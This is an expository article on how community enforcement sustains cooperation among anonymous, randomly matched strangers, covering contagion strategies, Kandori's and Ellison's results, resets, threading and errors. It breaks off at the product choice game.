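# Community enforcement: how cooperation among anonymous, randomly matched strangers is sustained and how it fails

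## The problem of punishing a stranger who cheats

Community enforcement is the punishment of a cheat by people other than the one cheated. Game theorists study it because much trade and mutual help takes place between people who will not meet again. At least one side can usually exploit the other, and the threat of retaliation by the victim does little to deter a cheat the victim will never deal with again. Courts rarely step in over small sums, so the remaining deterrent is how everyone else treats the cheat afterwards. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended the theory of long-term relationships to this situation, in which partners change over time and others punish a defection against one person.

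Online marketplaces are an everyday example of this problem. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) traced 168,680 sales by 1,000 eBay sellers over five months in 1999. Of the seller–buyer pairs, 89.0% dealt with each other exactly once. Most repeat dealings fell within a few days of each other, so even these look more like one transaction than a relationship. Buyers had to pay before they saw the goods. A seller who sent junk had little to fear if that buyer refused to come back, since the buyer was unlikely to come back anyway. Only other buyers could hurt the seller by refusing to buy, but they had not seen the seller cheat.

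### Two partners who keep meeting

The standard model of such a dealing is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates (C), say by shipping what was promised, or defects (D). Neither sees the other's choice before making their own. The payoffs to one player are:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays C** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Player plays D** | 1 + g | 0 |

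The extra gain from cheating a cooperator is g, and the loss from being cheated is ℓ. Both are positive. Theorists usually also assume that g is smaller than 1 + ℓ, which rules out games where the pair would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. A player gets more from D whatever the partner does: 1 + g instead of 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −ℓ if the partner defects. In a single meeting, both players therefore defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

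Two numbers are enough to describe any prisoner's dilemma. To get them, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments, subtract the mutual-defection payoff from every entry and then divide by the difference between the mutual-cooperation and mutual-defection payoffs. For example, Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, paid laboratory subjects 20 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection, 30 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing for cooperating against a defector. In the notation above, that game has g = 1 and ℓ = 1.

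Now suppose the same two people play round after round. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. It can represent patience or the probability that there will be a next round. Duffy and Ochs used it as a probability. After each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 100, and the game continued if the number was 90 or less, so δ was 0.9.

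Suppose both players follow a simple rule: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps to the rule gets 1 in every round, which is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who cheats gets 1 + g now and 0 in every later round. Keeping to the rule is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 0.2 the threshold is 1/6, so even very impatient partners can cooperate. With g = 1, as in the laboratory game, it is 1/2. The threshold does not depend on the loss ℓ, because the player considering cheating is never cheated in this calculation. The threat is also believable, because once each player expects the other to defect forever, neither can do better than to defect.

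Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, gives the same condition in a general form: the one-off gain from cheating must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times what the cheat loses per round once cooperation ends. This condition does not depend on the number of players. If everyone could see everything, a million people who changed partners every round could sustain cooperation at the same δ as a fixed pair, since all of them could punish a cheat, or abandon cooperation altogether, in the next round. A large population is an obstacle because people in it see so little of what the others do.

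### Partners who change every round

The anonymous random matching model isolates this difficulty. In every round, N players, where N is even, are paired at random, and each player is equally likely to meet any of the other N − 1. Players cannot recognise their partners. At the end of the round, each player learns what their partner did but nothing about any other match.

This line of work starts with Rosenthal's *Sequences of Games with Varying Opponents* (1979), which considers players who face one game after another, not necessarily against the same opponents. The players form simple, unchanging hypotheses about how opponents behave, and Rosenthal looks for conditions under which those hypotheses are right on average and everyone's actions are optimal given them. As Heller and Mohlin describe the model in *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), each player sees the current partner's last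 action. Players in the fully anonymous model described above do not have this information.

It helps to remove the information in two steps. Suppose first that partners change at random but people do recognise each other and remember. Each player can then run the fixed-pair rule separately with every other player. The trouble is that any given pair meets only once in N − 1 rounds on average, so the victim's retaliation arrives late and seldom. The expected future loss from cheating one partner shrinks from δ/(1 − δ) to that amount divided by N − 1, and the condition becomes

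δ ≥ g(N − 1)/(1 + g(N − 1)).

For N = 2 this is the old threshold. With g = 0.2, it rises from 1/6 for a pair to about 0.95 for a hundred people and 0.9995 for ten thousand. Personal retaliation still works in principle, but players must be more patient as the population grows.

If players also cannot recognise one another, even this slow remedy fails, because a victim cannot single out the cheat however long they wait. If nobody's later behaviour depends on what a player does today, today's choice is in effect a one-shot choice, in which D always gives the higher payoff. Cooperation can survive only if people whom the cheat has never harmed respond to the cheating. Duffy and Ochs, following Kandori, distinguish personal enforcement, in which the victim retaliates, from community enforcement, in which others do. Similarly, *The Evolution of Norms* reserves the term "social norm" for rules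 that require even people unaffected by a violation to punish it.

Relying on third parties raises two difficulties, and most of the theory is an attempt to deal with one or the other.

Before a third party can punish a cheat, they have to learn that the person cheated. After each round, exactly one other person knows what each player did, so the information has to get from the victim to whoever meets the cheat next. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, distinguish this situation from one in which society as a whole lacks the information, as when the members of a cartel see only the market price and cannot work out who undercut the others.

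The third party also needs a reason to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing means playing D, which yields more within the round but can hurt the punisher later. Others may take the punisher for a cheat and punish them in turn, or the punishment may set off more defection and help destroy the cooperation the punisher was benefiting from. Duffy and Ochs note that in a population where defection leads to more defection, the threat is credible only if someone who has just suffered a defection gains more by defecting at the next opportunity than by cooperating. People also need a reason to pass on information. An eBay buyer who writes a review spends time for the benefit of later buyers, so a purely self-interested buyer would be expected to leave the job to others. Resnick and Zeckhauser still found that buyers left feedback on more than half of their purchases. They suspect a mixture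 of courtesy and something like civic duty, neither of which the basic model contains.

### What counts as a solution

A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan for what to do after everything a player might have seen. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing their own while the others keep theirs. If everyone follows a cooperative plan, no one ever defects, and the parts of the plan that deal with defection are never used. Events that occur when everyone follows the equilibrium are on path, and whatever happens after someone has deviated is off path. Nash equilibrium requires players to act sensibly only on path. Off path, a plan may prescribe a punishment that nobody would want to carry out, and the threat still deters because nobody has to carry it out in equilibrium.

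Sequential equilibrium closes this loophole. It requires every prescribed action, including punishment, to be in the player's interest when it is taken, given reasonable beliefs about what has happened so far. Reasonable beliefs are those that would arise if all players made very rare mistakes independently of each other. A player who meets a defection therefore cannot justify defecting in reply by supposing that the entire population turned to defection at once. If the defection comes in the first round, the player must conclude that this one partner made a mistake and that almost everybody else is still cooperating. Whether punishing is in the player's interest given that belief is a much harder question, and the difference between the two equilibrium concepts matters a good deal for what anonymous strangers can achieve.

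Results in this field fall into two opposed families. Under a folk theorem, patient players can sustain nearly every mutually acceptable payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, "acceptable" means better than 0, the amount a player can secure by always defecting. The name covers any result of this form, and there are many, for different assumptions about who sees what. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, remark that one can read folk theorems as good news or bad. Full cooperation is an equilibrium, but so are permanent defection and almost anything in between, and the theorem doesn't predict which of these a real population would reach. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this abundance "an embarrassment of riches."

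An anti-folk theorem is a result showing that players can sustain almost nothing beyond one-shot play. Pai, Roth and Ullman prove one for large games in which any one person's action barely changes what the others observe. They show that if the discount factor δ stays fixed while the population grows, play in every round must come close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

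### Patience and population size

Folk and anti-folk theorems can both be true of the same game because they often concern different limits. In those cases, the folk theorem holds the population size N fixed as the discount factor δ approaches 1, while the anti-folk theorem holds δ fixed as N grows.

The answers differ because punishment is delayed. If cheating lowers the cheat's payoff by 1 per round, starting T rounds after the offence, the total loss, discounted to the moment of cheating, is δᵀ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and a temptation of g = 0.2, this punishment deters cheating only if it starts within 37 rounds. With δ = 0.99, the limit is 618 rounds. In a population of fixed size, the delay is finite, so sufficiently patient players will always care about the punishment. If δ is instead fixed at 0.9, the limit stays at 37 rounds however many people there are, and a delay that grows with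 the population must eventually exceed it.

We therefore learn little from a theorem of the first kind about a city of a million people who are very patient, but not astronomically so. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that players may be patient without being patient relative to the population size. For random matching, they use the product (1 − δ)N, which measures how long a given pair waits between meetings, weighted by how heavily the players discount the future. Suppose N = 1,000, and compare two values of δ that both look close to 1. At δ = 0.99 the product is 10, and personal retaliation among people who recognise each other deters only temptations up to about g = 0.1. At δ = 0.9999 the product is 0.1, and retaliation deters temptations a hundred times larger.

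Some impossibility results do not depend on the order of limits. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, point out that most earlier anti-folk theorems hold the discount factor δ fixed, so cooperation might still be possible if players were more patient. Their own result, which adds a few players who defect whatever the incentives, holds for every δ.

How fast the delay grows with N depends on how news of the cheating travels from the victim to the cheat's later partners. A victim can spread it by defecting against others, who then learn that something has gone wrong but not who started it. A record works better because it stays attached to the cheat and the next partner can read it before choosing, as an eBay buyer reads a seller's ratings. Where nobody keeps records, people who meet can talk about third parties, provided that they know each other by name and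 have some reason to tell the truth. Tokens such as money are a fourth channel and do not require names, since a stranger who can pay has presumably earned the money by doing something for somebody else.

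## Contagion: how one defection spreads and why that deters it

Anonymous players cannot warn each other about a cheat, but they can change how they play, and their later partners will notice. Kandori showed that this can be enough to sustain cooperation, even if nobody knows anything beyond their own experience. (The paper's other main result gives each player a visible label that reflects past conduct.)

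Everyone follows the contagion strategy. A player cooperates until either side defects in one of their matches, then defects in every later round, whoever the partner is. This applies even when the player was the one who defected, so someone who cheats once goes on cheating. "Defector" therefore covers the original cheat, the victim, the people the victim then defects against, and so on.

If all players follow the strategy, nobody defects and each earns 1 per round, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − δ). Whether the threat deters cheating depends on how quickly a defection would spread back to the player who started it.

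### From one defector to all of them

Let k be the number of defectors at the start of a round. A given defector meets one of the N − k cooperators with probability

σₖ = (N − k)/(N − 1).

Every match between a defector and a cooperator creates one new defector. Each defector meets only one person per round, so k, the number of defectors, can at most double each round, and it never falls. Because each round's pairings are independent of earlier ones, the probability of each possible value of k in the next round depends only on its current value, which makes the process a Markov chain.

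With four players, the whole chain fits in a small table:

| Defectors now (k) | Chance that a given defector meets a cooperator (σₖ) | Defectors in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2 with probability 1/3; 4 with probability 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

A lone cheat always meets a cooperator, so one defector becomes two. In the next round, the cheat and the victim meet each other with probability 1/3, in which case the number of defectors stays at two. Otherwise each of them meets one of the two remaining cooperators, and all four players end up defecting. A single defection can't lead to exactly three defectors if everyone follows the strategy, but that case matters below, when a victim considers holding back.

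From the same table, the average time to full defection is 2.5 rounds. The first round produces a second defector, and each later round completes the spread with probability 2/3, which takes another 1.5 rounds on average.

### What a cheat earns

Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, condense this process into a single number, the contact rate φₖ. It is the average rate at which a defector will meet cooperators from now on, with each future round weighted by the discount factor:

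φₖ = (1 − δ) × (σₖ + δ × [expected σ one round later] + δ² × [expected σ two rounds later] + …).

In matrix form, if Q is the table of transition probabilities, I the identity matrix and σ the column of meeting probabilities, the contact rates for all values of k are

φ = (1 − δ)(I − δQ)⁻¹σ.

A defector earns 1 + g from a cooperator and 0 from another defector, so the total payoff from the current round onwards is φₖ(1 + g)/(1 − δ). A player tempted to be the first cheat compares this, at k = 1, with the 1/(1 − δ) from continued cooperation. Cooperating is at least as good when

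φ₁ ≤ 1/(1 + g).

For four players there is no need to invert a matrix. Write v₁ and v₂ for a defector's total payoff when there are one and two defectors. With two, the defector has a 2/3 chance of earning 1 + g, after which everyone defects and there is nothing more to earn. With probability 1/3 the defector earns nothing and faces the same situation a round later. So

v₂ = (2/3)(1 + g) + (δ/3)v₂, which gives v₂ = 2(1 + g)/(3 − δ).

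The original cheat earns 1 + g immediately and then v₂ from the next round on:

v₁ = (1 + g) + δv₂ = (1 + g)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ).

Cooperation is therefore optimal on path when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 + g)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ).

With g = 0.2, this means δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.5, continued cooperation is worth 2 and cheating about 1.7. At δ = 0.2, the values are 1.25 and about 1.37, so cheating is better. The loss ℓ doesn't matter here, because a player who cheats and then keeps defecting never cooperates with a defector.

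Contagion punishes a cheat later than if everyone retaliated at once, but sooner than if only the victim did. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, give thresholds for all three cases in a game they designed for groups of four laboratory subjects. The game paid 25 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection, 30 for cheating a cooperator and 5 for being cheated, so g and ℓ are both 1/3. δ must be at least 0.25 if everyone sees every defection and responds to it, 0.443 under contagion, and 0.5 if players can recognise each other and only the victim retaliates.

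Very patient players lose more by cheating than they gain. A defector can exploit each cooperator only once, because the cooperator then becomes a defector too. In a group of four, a defector will exploit two cooperators on average, however long the game lasts. The defector earns about 2(1 + g) in total from exploiting them, but gives up a payoff of 1 in every round for the rest of the game. The same reasoning works for any finite population. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, lecture slides on community enforcement, states the general result that for every g, ℓ and N, the contagion strategy is a Nash equilibrium if δ is high enough.

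*Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma* (Harrington 1995) develops a similar idea in a setting closer to ordinary life. People have regular partners but also meet strangers they never expect to see again, and they know little about anyone's past. Harrington shows that it can be optimal to follow a rule of thumb that treats regular partners and strangers alike, and that this rule produces cooperation with both. Someone can therefore have a selfish reason to be honest with a passing stranger, even if most of their dealings are with people they know. Wolitzky counts this paper among the early results on contagion, alongside Kandori's.

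### How much patience a large population needs

Contagion takes longer in a larger population, but the delay grows slowly with population size. A cooperator keeps cooperating only if their next partner also cooperates, so in a large population, if a share c of the players cooperate in one round, about c² will cooperate in the next. If one person in a thousand defects, the share of cooperators falls from 0.999 to 0.998, then to 0.996, with the number of defectors almost doubling each round at first. After ten rounds, about 36% still cooperate. The spread then slows because defectors increasingly meet each other, but after thirteen rounds almost no one cooperates. Wolitzky describes the path as approximately logistic, the S-shaped curve familiar from epidemics.

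In a population of a million, about 35% still cooperate after twenty rounds. Increasing the population from a thousand to a million delays the spread by only ten rounds, because ten doublings multiply the number of defectors by about a thousand.

The required patience grows just as slowly. Under the squaring rule with g = 0.2, δ must be at least roughly 0.82 for a thousand players and 0.91 for a million. If only the victim retaliated, the thresholds would be 0.995 and 0.999995. A cheat can expect to exploit only about ten cooperators in a population of a thousand, and about twenty in a population of a million, before defection has spread to everyone.

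For contagion to deter defection, (1 − δ) log N must generally be small. Wolitzky states that contagion strategies form a Nash equilibrium if this product goes to zero as the population grows. How small it must be in a given population depends on g. For g = 0.2 in the two populations above, the cut-off for (1 − δ) log₂ N is about 1.8.

As before, a fixed δ fails once the population is large enough. For example, a δ of 0.9 deters cheating among a thousand people but not quite among a million. Still, contagion is about as fast as any method that relies on people meeting in pairs, because even if everyone who knew about a cheat told each new partner, the number of informed people could at most double each round. Wolitzky therefore notes that a condition of this kind is almost necessary whenever information travels only through such meetings.

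### Why a victim might prefer not to retaliate

The argument so far requires only that players believe a victim would start defecting. Sequential equilibrium also requires that the victim would want to defect, which is harder to ensure when players are patient.

Suppose a player in the same group of four meets a defection in the first round. The victim should believe that nobody else has defected, so there are now two defectors, the cheat and the victim. The strategy requires the victim to defect in the second round. An alternative is to cooperate in that round and defect afterwards.

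The victim meets the cheat again with probability 1/3. If the victim cooperates in that match, he loses ℓ and doesn't slow the spread, since both players are already defectors.

With probability 2/3, the victim meets a cooperator, while the cheat meets the fourth player and turns them into a defector. If the victim defects, they earn 1 + g now and nothing afterwards, because nobody is left cooperating. If the victim cooperates, they earn only 1 now, but their partner remains a cooperator. The two meet again in the next round with probability 1/3, and the victim can then exploit the partner for 1 + g. In this case, by cooperating the victim gives up g now and gains δ(1 + g)/3 on average.

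Weighing the two cases by their probabilities, defecting is optimal only if (1/3)ℓ + (2/3)g ≥ (2/3)δ(1 + g)/3, or

2g + ℓ ≥ (2/3)δ(1 + g).

With g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, this means δ ≤ 0.625. The simple strategy is therefore a sequential equilibrium only when δ is between 1/3 and 0.625. Below that range, players are too impatient to be deterred from cheating, and above it they are too patient to carry out the punishment.

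With δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 10 and cheating only about 2.2 if everyone follows the strategy, which is more than enough to deter cheating. But a victim who meets a cooperator in the second round gets 1.2 by defecting immediately and 1.36 by waiting a round to defect. Waiting loses 0.1 if the victim meets the cheat again, but meeting a cooperator is twice as likely, so the victim prefers to wait. A potential cheat who anticipates this has less reason to fear contagion.

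The victim here holds back out of self-interest, so that there is still a cooperator to benefit from later. Wolitzky notes that in larger populations a patient player may want to hold back for several rounds.

The first victim has the weakest incentive to retaliate. As defection spreads, a player is more likely to meet a defector and lose ℓ by cooperating. Sparing a cooperator also achieves less, because someone else will probably turn them into a defector soon anyway. A player who believed that half the population was already defecting would readily defect too, but the spread has to start with someone who believes that almost everyone else is still cooperating.

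### Kandori's answer and its price

Kandori solved this by restricting attention to games in which a player who cooperates with a defector suffers a large loss, ℓ. As Pei states the theorem, for every g and N there is a level of ℓ above which the contagion strategy is a sequential equilibrium for all sufficiently patient players. If ℓ is large, even a small risk of meeting another defector outweighs what a victim could gain by continuing to cooperate to slow the spread.

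In the group of four with g = 0.2, retaliation is optimal at every δ if ℓ is at least 0.4. If g is 1/2 or more, no minimum ℓ is needed, because defecting against a cooperator is already attractive enough. Retaliation is also optimal at every δ in Camera and Casari's laboratory game, where g and ℓ both equal 1/3.

For a population of any size, Camera and Gioffré derive a simple sufficient condition:

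ℓ ≥ N − 2.

Defecting against a cooperator turns them into a defector, which lowers the player's future income by at most 1 + g. Since defecting also gains the player g immediately, the net benefit of cooperating with them instead is at most 1. But a player who cooperates with a defector loses ℓ. A victim who believes that the only defectors are the cheat and themselves is N − 2 times as likely to meet a cooperator as to meet the cheat. If ℓ is at least N − 2, the expected loss from cooperating is therefore at least as large as the expected benefit.

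The bound is 2 for four players, well above the 0.4 that was enough when g = 0.2, and 998 for a thousand players. If honest trade earned each side £10 more than mutual cheating, a trader who cooperated with a cheat would have to end up £9,980 worse off than if both had cheated.

This bound, too, is higher than necessary. If the first victim in a large population spares one cooperator, there will be three defectors instead of four after the next round, and the victim can expect to meet about 0.4 more cooperators over the rest of the game. With g = 0.2, those extra meetings are worth about 0.5 to a very patient player. Subtracting the 0.2 given up at the start leaves a net benefit of about 0.3, so the loss ℓ must be around 300 in a population of a thousand. That is still unrealistically large for most transactions, and it rises in proportion to N. Pei makes the same criticism, noting that the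 theorem doesn't cover every prisoner's dilemma and that the ℓ it requires becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

For the threat to deter defection, patience therefore has to grow only as fast as the logarithm of the population. But when g is small, the threat is credible to very patient players only if ℓ, the loss from being cheated, grows as fast as the population itself. Needing an implausibly large ℓ is a problem for this strategy, but it does not rule out cooperation by other means.

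Camera and Gioffré consider players who also see what some randomly chosen people outside their own match did, without learning who they are. Defection then spreads faster, so less patient players can be deterred. A victim of defection also gains less by continuing to cooperate, because the partner they spare may defect anyway after seeing a defection elsewhere. The minimum ℓ needed to make punishment credible is therefore no higher than before, and can be lower.

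### One mistake ends cooperation

A contagion that deters cheating will also spread after an accidental defection, because players can't tell a mistake from deliberate cheating. Once they start defecting, the strategy never has them return to cooperation. Suppose that in a population of a thousand, each person has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of defecting by mistake in any round. The first mistake will come after about ten rounds on average, and ten rounds after that, most of the population will be defecting.

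Kandori's original paper warned that under contagion "innocent players will necessarily be punished" and that a little noise causes cooperation to collapse completely, as quoted in Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020). He thought this might be "the main reason why we do not observe such a norm very often", and argued that norms should be judged by their robustness as well as by their equilibrium payoffs. Camera and Casari expected more errors in larger groups, so they designed their experiment with groups of four, the smallest in which anonymous pairwise matching is possible.

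Cooperation collapses completely because the simple strategy punishes everyone, forever, for any defection. This is usually more punishment than deterrence requires. In the group of four with g = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, a cheat would lose nearly eight units of future payoff, when a much smaller loss would have been enough to deter cheating. The excess also causes the credibility problem, since victims hold back from punishing only because full contagion would destroy so much. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) made the punishment milder by occasionally resetting everyone to cooperation or by splitting the game into separate threads, and concluded that contagion "need not be extraordinarily fragile".

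## Repairing contagion: resets, threading and small errors

The simple contagion strategy fails among patient players because the first victim would rather keep cooperating for a while than help destroy the remaining cooperation. Ellison's repair, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, relies on a difference between starting a contagion and joining one. In both cases, a player who defects against a cooperator gains g and turns that cooperator into a defector, but one more defector does less damage when other people are already defecting.

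To see why, suppose that all future pairings are fixed in advance and that one extra person, Ann, starts defecting today. Her defection harms another player in a later round only if a chain of defections starting with Ann has reached that player's partner and no chain starting with anyone else has. The pairings alone determine whom Ann's chain reaches, but the more other defectors there are, the fewer people their chains have missed. Pei formalizes this argument, which holds for every sequence of pairings and therefore on average.

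The group of four from the last section, with g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, shows how this helps. At δ = 1/3, the lowest value at which contagion deters cheating, a defector's total future payoff is 1.5 if nobody else is defecting, 0.9 if there are two defectors in total, 0.4 if there are three and 0 if there are four. Each additional defector lowers this payoff by less than the one before, first by 0.6, then by 0.5 and then by 0.4.

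Permanent cooperation is also worth 1.5 at this δ. A player who cheats gains 0.2 now but starts the next round as one of two defectors, with a future payoff of 0.9 instead of 1.5. Multiplied by the discount factor of 1/3, that loss of 0.6 exactly equals the gain of 0.2, so the player is indifferent about cheating. Suppose the victim meets a cooperator in the second round, while the cheat is turning the fourth player into a defector. Defecting gains the victim 0.2, but the next round then has four defectors instead of three, which lowers the victim's future payoff by 0.4, or only about 0.13 after discounting. If the victim meets the cheat instead, cooperating just loses ℓ. The victim therefore prefers to defect in both cases.

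The same reasoning works for any g, ℓ and N. If the punishment is just severe enough to make players indifferent about starting a contagion, anyone who knows one has started will want to continue it. At δ = 0.9 the punishment is far more severe than that, so Ellison looked for ways to soften it.

### Resets

One way to end contagion is to show everyone the same random number between 0 and 1 in each round. If the number is at most q, any contagion continues. If it is higher, all defectors go back to cooperating. If q = 1, contagion is permanent. With a lower q, a cheat escapes punishment altogether with probability 1 − q, because the reset may come in the next round.

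After a reset, earlier defections no longer matter. A player's action today can therefore affect their payoff t rounds later only if no reset occurs in between. This has probability qᵗ, and the player discounts that payoff by δᵗ. Players thus weigh the consequences of defecting as if contagion were permanent and their discount factor were qδ.

Camera and Gioffré substitute qδ for δ in their formulas for contagion. In the group of four, permanent contagion was a sequential equilibrium for δ between 1/3 and 0.625. With resets, qδ must lie in that range, so if δ = 0.9, q can be anything from 0.370 to 0.694.

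If q = 0.5, the punishment after a defection lasts one round on average. A cheat loses about 0.4 in future payoff, which is far less than the loss of nearly 8 under permanent contagion but still more than the 0.2 gained by cheating. A victim who meets a cooperator in the next round gives up 0.2 by delaying defection and can expect to recover only 0.18, so delaying is no longer worthwhile.

For any population, a suitable q is the discount factor at which players would be indifferent about setting off a permanent contagion, divided by their actual discount factor. This works however small the loss ℓ is, so Kandori's requirement of a large ℓ is unnecessary. In the group of four, q can range from 0.370 to 0.556 even when ℓ = 0.

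Resets don't help impatient players sustain cooperation. Camera and Gioffré point out that the prospect of a return to cooperation makes cheating more attractive, so deterring it requires at least as much patience as it would without resets.

In larger populations, contagion must last longer to deter cheating, so q has to be higher. For a thousand players with g = 0.2, permanent contagion deters cheating when δ is at least roughly 0.82, so very patient players would also set q at about 0.82. More than half of contagions would then end with no more than 16 people defecting. Only about one in seven would last the ten rounds it takes for most of the population to defect.

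### Threading

Ellison's other device uses the calendar instead of the public number. The players treat the game as n separate games, or threads, which they play in rotation. A defection in one thread affects behaviour only in that thread.

Suppose there is one round a day and one thread for each day of the week. Someone who meets a defection on a Tuesday keeps cooperating from Wednesday to Monday, then defects the following Tuesday. Whoever they meet that day defects on later Tuesdays. Contagion within the Tuesday thread is permanent and follows the simple strategy exactly, but it spreads only once a week. With δ = 0.9, a payoff seven rounds away is weighted by 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which is within the range that works for the group of four.

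Any number of threads from five to ten would work. With four, the weight is 0.66 and victims are still too patient to punish. With eleven, it is 0.31 and players are too impatient to be deterred. At δ = 0.99, any number from 47 to 109 would work.

In some games the workable range is much narrower, and increasing n by one could move δⁿ from above the range to below it. These steps become smaller as δ approaches 1, so sufficiently patient players can always find a number of threads that puts δⁿ within the range, without needing a public signal.

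In *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships*, Camera and Gioffré (2024) apply a similar idea to people who keep the same partner for a fixed number of rounds before being reassigned, like consultants moving between projects. If someone cheats in the last round of a project, for example, the victim defects in the last round of every later project. Once both players in a pair have learned of the defection, they can still cooperate in the other rounds. As with resets, the milder punishment deters cheating less, but players have more reason to carry out the punishment.

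### What a mistake costs

Suppose each player has a small probability ε of defecting by mistake in any round, independently of other players and earlier rounds. If players were exactly indifferent about cheating, even very rare mistakes could make them cheat. Ellison therefore sets q slightly higher, so that cooperators strictly prefer to cooperate and victims strictly prefer to punish. A small enough ε then changes neither preference.

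In the group of four, with q = 0.5 and ε = 1/1,000, someone makes a mistake about once every 250 rounds, and one round of punishment follows on average. Even if everyone earned nothing during that round, mistakes would reduce the average payoff by only about half a percent.

Greater patience doesn't make the punishment longer. As δ approaches 1, the q that makes players indifferent about cheating falls towards 1/3 in this example, and it stays below 1 in any population. The average punishment therefore remains finite, while the future that players care about keeps growing. Ellison shows that for a given population, average payoffs approach those of full cooperation if δ first goes to 1 and ε then goes to 0.

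Threading is less robust, because nothing restores cooperation in a thread that has lost it. With the same error rate and a thread for each day of the week, cooperation in the Tuesday thread would last about 250 Tuesdays on average, or nearly five years. It would eventually end in the other threads too. Pei notes that cooperation breaks down in the long run, yet payoffs are still close to 1 if players are very patient and errors very rare. This is possible because more patient players use more threads, so the rounds of each thread are further apart. If errors are rare enough, each thread breaks down so late that players almost entirely discount the loss.

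These results assume that the population stays fixed while errors become rarer. Wolitzky points out that they fail if the population grows while the expected number of errors per round, Nε, stays constant, and even more so if ε itself stays constant.

If a million people each make a mistake once in a million rounds, someone makes one in most rounds, and five rounds after a reset about 31 people are defecting on average. Even a player who has met only cooperators knows this. If that player cheats, a thirty-second defector brings the spread forward by only about a twentieth of a round, and the resulting loss is much smaller than the gain of 0.2. An extra defection does less damage when others are already defecting, which makes people willing to punish but in this case also makes them willing to cheat.

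Resets also rely on the assumption that errors are independent across rounds. A person who defects in every round sets off a new contagion after each reset, so other players may reasonably doubt that it is worth cooperating again.

When mistakes are common, even the best arrangement can fall well short of full cooperation. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies an infinite population in which players have more information than in Ellison's model, because they can see how their partner's earlier dealings turned out. A dealing succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails if either defects. After a failure, a cooperator becomes a defector only with some probability, but then remains one until they leave the population.

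Fudenberg and Wolitzky consider equilibria in which no pair settles for mutual defection when both would be better off cooperating, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. Among these, the tolerant form of contagion is the best available when players stay in the population long enough. The share of players who cooperate is then

μ = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p],

and the average payoff is μ², the probability that two cooperators meet. With g = 0.2, the average payoff is 0.995 if 99% of honest dealings succeed, 0.94 if 90% do, and 0.58 if 60% do. If fewer than about 56% succeed, the expression under the root is negative and cooperation is impossible. With g = 0.5, it is already impossible when fewer than eight in nine succeed.

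More noise or a larger temptation reduces payoffs faster in such a community than in a fixed partnership, because a failed dealing can also lead to defection against people who had no part in it. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement is comparatively good at supporting low-stakes dealings, such as exchanging advice or recommending people for jobs.

### What the players have to agree on

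The results so far assume that all players have the same discount factor and know its value. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) calls common knowledge of the exact discount factor "undoubtedly a strong assumption" and notes that the standard theory's predictions depend on it.

With resets, q = 0.6 works in the group of four for every δ above 0.56, however close to 1. It works even if the four players have different discount factors, because each compares only their own gains and losses. Ellison proves that for any population, a single q suits all sufficiently patient players.

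A fixed number of threads works over a narrower range of δ. Seven threads work for the group of four only if every player's δ is between about 0.855 and 0.935. A player more patient than that would prefer not to punish.

The players also have to return to cooperation simultaneously. They only slightly prefer cooperating to defecting even when everyone else cooperates, so a reset may fail entirely if some of them expect others to ignore it. One player who misses the signal and keeps defecting will also restart the contagion. The signal must therefore be impossible to miss, and all players must already know which values mean forgiveness. Wolitzky calls the realism of both devices debatable, but they are enough to prove that anonymous cooperation can be a sequential equilibrium.

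Threading requires a common calendar instead. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) proves a more general result that also does without public signals, but it too relies on all players keeping the same count of rounds. With one thread for each day of the week, a trader who has lost track of the date may punish Tuesday's defection on a Wednesday. The partner can't tell that this is a mistake, and will defect on Wednesdays from then on.

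## Folk theorems: what anonymous strangers can sustain beyond mutual cooperation

Contagion works in the prisoner's dilemma partly because players punish by defecting, which always gives them a higher payoff within the round. Ellison therefore only had to make the later consequences of defecting mild enough for players to be willing to punish. In many ordinary dealings, however, refusing to cooperate lowers the refuser's own immediate payoff, and milder consequences later don't remove that loss.

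### When punishing costs the punisher

Wolitzky illustrates the problem with the product choice game. A seller supplies high or low quality, and a buyer decides whether to buy without seeing which. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell, and g, ℓ and c are all positive:

| | Buyer buys | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 1, 1 | −ℓ, 0 |
| **Low quality** | 1 + g, −c | 0, 0 |

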